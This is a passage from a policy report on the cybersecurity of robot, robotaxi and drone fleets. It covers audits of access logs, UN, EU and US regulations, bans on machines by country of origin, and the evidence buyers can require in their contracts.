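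The company can compare the recordings that staff opened with the requests that managers approved. Every police viewing should match a request number, and a cluster of unmatched viewings may mean an employee is doing favours for a friend in the department. Once a supervisor has sent the police a link to a live camera feed, officers can watch without making another request, so links should expire within hours.

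Some changes in how the recordings are used never appear in the access log. A supplier may add number-plate reading in an ordinary software update, which the company can catch by checking the release notes for new kinds of search. An engineer may move old video into a training set that has no deletion date, which the company can catch by searching all its servers for street video older than 14 days.

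An outside auditor can match a police department's drone flight log against its emergency calls. If 630 of a city's 700 monthly flights match a call, the department should explain the other 70. The auditor should also look at how long each drone stayed after the officers left, and at flights whose only recorded reason is a word such as "patrol".

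## What the law requires and what a buyer can ask for

As of 5 December 2026, most security laws for automated machines apply to the companies that make them. A fleet company that buys its robots and rents its server may have few security duties beyond those in privacy law, so it has to get much of its protection through contracts.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Machines it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
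| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | Vehicle makers | Cars, vans, buses, lorries | Compulsory for new vehicles in the EU since July 2024; no force in the US |
| UN Regulation 185 | Vehicle makers | Road vehicles that drive themselves | Not in force before 30 January 2027 |
| US guidance on remote assistance | Nobody | Driverless road vehicles | Comments open until July 2027 |
| US rule on drones flying out of sight | Drone companies | Drones | Final text under review |
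| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of connected products | Home and delivery robots, many drones | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 |
| US connected-vehicle rule | Vehicle makers and importers | Vehicles under 10,001 pounds | Software ban since 17 March 2026 |
| US listing of foreign-made devices | Makers and importers | Drones and mobile robots | Drones since December 2025, robots since July 2026 |

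### Road vehicles

UN Regulation 155 covers cybersecurity, and Regulation 156 covers software updates. In countries that apply them, a maker can't get a new type of vehicle approved until it has shown an official body how it manages both. Regulation 155 requires the maker to identify threats to the vehicle, including those that come through suppliers and servers, and to keep watching for attacks on vehicles it has already sold. Regulation 156 requires it to protect updates from tampering and to make sure that a failed update leaves the vehicle safe.

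A new bus like the Yutong that Ruter tested in Oslo falls under both regulations. Neither forbids the maker's standing access, because they treat the maker as responsible for managing the risk. They also don't give the buyer a right to approve each update, and they set no rules for the fleet company's own accounts and operators.

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum approved the first worldwide rules for automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One version, Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. The other is a global technical regulation, which each country must write into its own law before enforcing it, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

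The United Nations (2026) sent Regulation 185 to governments on 30 July. It takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, and any country may still decline to apply it. China's standard, GB 44721-2026, takes effect in July 2027.

Regulation 185 relies less on fixed tests than on the maker's safety management, its evidence that the vehicle is safe, and its reports on vehicles in use, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects UN vehicle documents. This approach suits remote assistance, since a test track can't show whether a control room will cope with a citywide power cut. But the text hardly deals with remote assistance. According to a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the draft mentioned remote support 19 times but defined only remote termination, which means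 switching off the automated driving from a distance.

In October, Britain proposed separate definitions for remote termination, fleet management, remote assistance and remote driving. It also suggested possible requirements for what a vehicle must do when expected remote support doesn't arrive, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Such a requirement would apply on a night like the one in San Francisco. The working group plans this second phase for 2026 to 2028, so a binding UN rule on remote assistance is probably at least two years away.

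The new regulation does not cover pavement delivery robots. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the UN's expert groups thought these robots might need their own vehicle category.

The EU already approves driverless vehicles under a 2022 law, which limits each type to 1,500 registrations a year. If all its cars were of one type, a fleet the size of Waymo's in October (4,000 cars) would take nearly three years to register. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* lifted this limit for cars that park themselves at no more than 30 kilometres an hour.

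The same regulation requires makers to extend their safety management to any organisation that helps put their automated driving into use, for example through contracts. A firm that supplies remote assistants would presumably count. For self-parking cars, the maker must also ensure that any outside information the car needs is secure and available, and write a manual that says who is responsible for each task. A city could copy both requirements into an agreement with a robotaxi company.

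### American guidance and bills

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. Since Senator Markey's office published its findings in March, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator, has started work on the subject but has not required anything.

On 25 June NHTSA withdrew a proposed programme that would have let developers volunteer to report and publish safety information. According to *The On-Ramp* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Venable, NHTSA thought its newer initiatives served the purpose better. At the end of July it began to update its 2017 guidance for automated vehicles. The updated guidance will be voluntary and may include a chapter on remote assistance and operational oversight.

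NHTSA is also paying $5 million over three years for a partnership with an industry standards group to develop performance standards. Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety, a campaign group, objects that this should not replace binding federal rules, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*. The objection is sound on remote assistance, because companies have already declined to publish basic figures and a voluntary standard could not require them to.

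Congress has not filled the gap either. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would have created a federal framework and stopped states from banning driverless passenger cars, but a House committee left it out of the large transport bill it passed in the spring. That bill does cover driverless trucks, including a safety case that the maker prepares. Over the summer, Eno thought Congress was unlikely to pass a law on passenger vehicles in the current session. A separate bill from late July would make NHTSA set minimum standards for how driverless vehicles behave around emergency services.

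Two existing federal powers come closer to binding a fleet company. NHTSA has ordered companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. If an intruder spent a week watching passengers through the cameras but caused no crash, the order would not require the company to report it.

NHTSA can also attach conditions when it exempts a vehicle from the ordinary design standards, for example because it has no brake pedal. In July it gave Zoox such an exemption for 2,500 vehicles over two years. *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency now sets operating terms for each company and can change them later. NHTSA could require a minimum number of remote assistants as one of those terms. A robotaxi that meets the ordinary standards needs no exemption, so NHTSA can't impose conditions on it this way.

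### Drones beyond the pilot's sight

Congress gave the FAA until 7 December 2026 to finish Part 108, a general rule on drones that fly out of their pilot's sight. By Gayed's count in *The FAA Has Seven Days Left on Its Drone Rule* (2026), the White House had been reviewing the rule for 143 days as of 30 November.

The rule that the FAA proposed in August 2025 would require drone companies to adopt policies for protecting their networks and data from intruders. *The Great Drone Debate* (Daleo, 2026) describes the safety fears that the proposal also raised. The final rule may differ. Until the FAA publishes it, a company can't rely on it for permission to have one person oversee more aircraft, and the limits in individual waivers still apply.

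A city that receives a proposal for drone deliveries should ask for a copy of the waiver and check how many drones it allows, where they may fly and when it expires. A contract that runs for several years should also say what happens if the general rule later allows more drones per pilot than the city agreed to.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers almost any product that connects to a network, including robot vacuum cleaners and, most likely, pavement robots. Cars and certified aircraft are covered by separate rules. If a product needs its maker's server to perform one of its functions, the Act treats that server as part of the product and so covers faults like the one on DJI's server.

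The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026) and also apply to products sold earlier. A maker must report when it learns that attackers are exploiting a weakness in its product or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. An early warning is due within 24 hours and the main notification within 72 hours (itcko, *Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). The final report on a weakness is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Makers send all of these through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA, *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*). Before these duties began, disclosure was mostly voluntary, according to *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026).

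If the Ecovacs intrusions of 2024 had happened this autumn, the 24 hours would have started once the company had reliable evidence of them. The theft of Unitree's management key would probably have counted too. Azdoufal's discovery of the Romo fault probably would not have, because he was not a malicious attacker, but the few unexplained exceptions in DJI's records might have.

These reports go to the authorities. The maker must also inform affected users, but the Act doesn't say within how many hours, so a fleet company could find out much later than the authorities do.

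The remaining duties start on 11 December 2027, when makers will have to keep a component list, maintain an address for fault reports, and normally provide security updates for at least five years. These duties mostly won't apply to robots already on the market by then, so a company ordering robots for 2027 should ask the maker to meet them early.

A different EU law, the NIS2 directive, can apply to the fleet company itself. It requires medium-sized and large courier firms, among many others, to manage security risks, including those from suppliers, and to report significant incidents. National laws fill in the details. A company that delivers parcels by robot should ask a lawyer whether it counts as a courier.

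### Bans by country of origin

The US government has moved faster to regulate where machines come from than how securely they work. Under its January 2025 rule on connected vehicles, since 17 March 2026 new cars on sale in the US may not contain connectivity or automated-driving software from Chinese or Russian suppliers without an authorisation, according to DLA Piper's *Connected vehicles rule takes effect* (2026). From model year 2027, companies with close enough ties to either country can't sell certain connected vehicles in the US at all. A ban on connectivity hardware starts with model year 2030.

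The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the rule excludes vehicles already on the road and those of 10,001 pounds (4.5 tonnes) or more, so it does not cover a city bus like Oslo's Yutong. Venable reports that the government lists a rule for heavier vehicles only as a long-term project. A Senate committee unanimously approved a wider bill, the Connected Vehicle Security Act, on 22 July, but senators were still debating how far it should cover battery parts. Ruter's findings are relevant to that debate because the connection it traced led to the battery and power supply.

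The US restricts foreign-made drones and robots through radio approvals. Almost every device that sends radio signals needs approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can sell it. On 22 December 2025 the FCC stopped approving new foreign-made drones and their critical components, according to Steptoe. On 28 July 2026 it also stopped approving new foreign-made mobile robots. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) describes these as networked robots over 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) that can navigate at least partly by themselves, so most pavement delivery robots would fit that description.

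Both listings apply to all foreign countries, and models that already had approval stay on sale. The FCC (2026) exempted drones that the US military has cleared and those that meet a "Buy American" standard, but only until 1 January 2027. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Expands Conditional Drone Approvals Under Covered List* (2026) reports that individual approvals, including those for Austrian and Slovenian makers, expire on 31 December 2026. Buyers ordering drones in January 2027 will need to check whether the government has extended the exemptions and approvals.

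The main argument for these bans is that a foreign government can compel a maker to help it. BIS's *Connected Vehicles* says companies from China and Russia may have to share data or allow remote access to vehicles in the United States. China's intelligence law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. Most protections available to a fleet company assume an honest maker. A signature check accepts a harmful update if the maker signed it, and a test of today's software can't show what the maker might be ordered to send next year.

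Critics answer that a ban doesn't fix poor design, and that American systems fail too, including those of SolarWinds, CrowdStrike and Viasat. Russian spies broke into SolarWinds without any legal power over it. Supporters can reply that the bans weren't meant to deal with ordinary faults, but the US has no federal equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act to cover those faults.

The drone and robot listings are also harder to defend than the vehicle rule, since they cover Austrian makers as well as Chinese ones. A European drone may contain Chinese parts, as many products do. That would justify checking the parts, as the vehicle rule does, but it doesn't explain why every new foreign drone needs a special exemption. By March, companies had begun to challenge the drone ban, according to *FCC Drone Ban Update Roundup* (2026).

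A ban can make existing machines less secure. Once a device category is on the list, FCC rules restrict changes to approved devices in that category, which could include software updates. *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the FCC has suspended these restrictions until 2029 for security updates to robots that already had approval. If the suspension lapses, owners could be left with robots that nobody may legally patch.

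A vendor's ownership can also change after the sale. iRobot, an American company, filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 under a plan to transfer ownership to its Chinese manufacturer. Checking ownership only at the time of purchase would not have protected a customer who chose iRobot to avoid Chinese access.

The case for a ban is strongest where one maker can reach many powerful machines and the buyer can't inspect or delay its updates, as with a city's buses or a police force's drones. A restaurant with three robot waiters can get most of the protection a ban would give by keeping them off the internet. The vehicle rule has moved towards judging suppliers individually. Since June, a supplier can apply to join an approved register if it shows that it has dealt with the security risk.

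The vehicle rule also requires companies to keep records that a buyer can ask to see. Hogan Lovells notes that companies filing declarations must research their supply chains and keep the documents, but no longer have to send component lists to the government with each declaration. A fleet company that wants the component list has to ask the supplier.

### What to put in the contract

A fleet company buying robots can make the following evidence a condition of the purchase. A city that only permits a robotaxi company to operate may have less power to require this evidence, depending on state law, but it can ask for it when the company wants something from the city, such as space at an airport.

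| Evidence | What to ask for | A reason to worry |
|---|---|---|
| Security test reports | The tester's scope, the software version, and every fault still open | The test covered the robot and left out the server |
| Request rates | Requests and waiting times in the ten busiest hours of the past year | The supplier offers only a yearly average |
| Loss-of-contact drills | Results for each machine, including failures, and a chance to watch one | Every robot passed, but the supplier tested five in its own yard |
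| Access logs | Everyone who saw or commanded the buyer's machines during a week the buyer chooses | Several people share one account name |
| Incident notice | A first warning within 24 hours of suspecting an intrusion | The clock starts only when the supplier has confirmed the cause |
| Exit plan | Working robots, keys and deleted recordings if the supplier fails | The robots can't start without the supplier's server |

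Drill results need the most careful reading. Suppose 20 robots lose contact and all 20 park properly. A fleet in which 14% of robots fail would still produce that result about one time in 20, and 14% of 500 robots is 70 robots standing in the way. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate that would go unnoticed equally often is about 1%, or five robots. The buyer doesn't need to pay for 300 runs at once, because the supplier can combine results from all customers whose robots ran the same software.

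The buyer can easily test the access logs. One of its staff asks the supplier's support desk to look at a particular robot at an agreed time, then checks a week later that the log shows who looked and for how long. If that session is missing, others may be missing. The supplier can replace employees' names with codes to protect their privacy, as long as each person keeps the same code.

Prompt notice of incidents reduces exposure the most for the least money. If an intruder can reach all 500 robots and the supplier waits two weeks to tell the buyer, the exposure is 168,000 machine-hours by the time the buyer can act. With notice after 24 hours, it is 12,000. Early warnings will sometimes be false, and a buyer that disconnects its robots each time will lose income, so the two sides should agree in advance on a first step, such as cutting off the supplier's access while the robots keep working.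 The contract should also require the supplier to correct its own statements. DJI announced that it had fixed the Romo fault while thousands of machines were still visible, and a fleet company might have reconnected its robots because of that announcement.

Suppliers will resist some of these terms. Waymo calls its intervention rates trade secrets, and a leaked full test report could help an attacker. A buyer can offer to read the documents at the supplier's office, or accept a summary signed by the testing firm. A company with 500 robots has little bargaining power against a maker with 100,000 in service, but several small buyers could jointly ask for one set of evidence, which the maker would only have to prepare once.

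The buyer needs an exit plan because the robots could stop working on the day the maker switches off its server. At $5,000 each, 500 robots cost $2.5 million. Some contracts require the maker to deposit its software with a third party, which releases it if the maker goes bankrupt. The deposit is of little use if nobody else can get the software working, so the contract should require a yearly trial in which the buyer, or a firm it hires, runs five robots for a week without the maker's server. The trial also shows which of the maker's accounts the buyer would have to close, and whether closing them stops anything the robots need.
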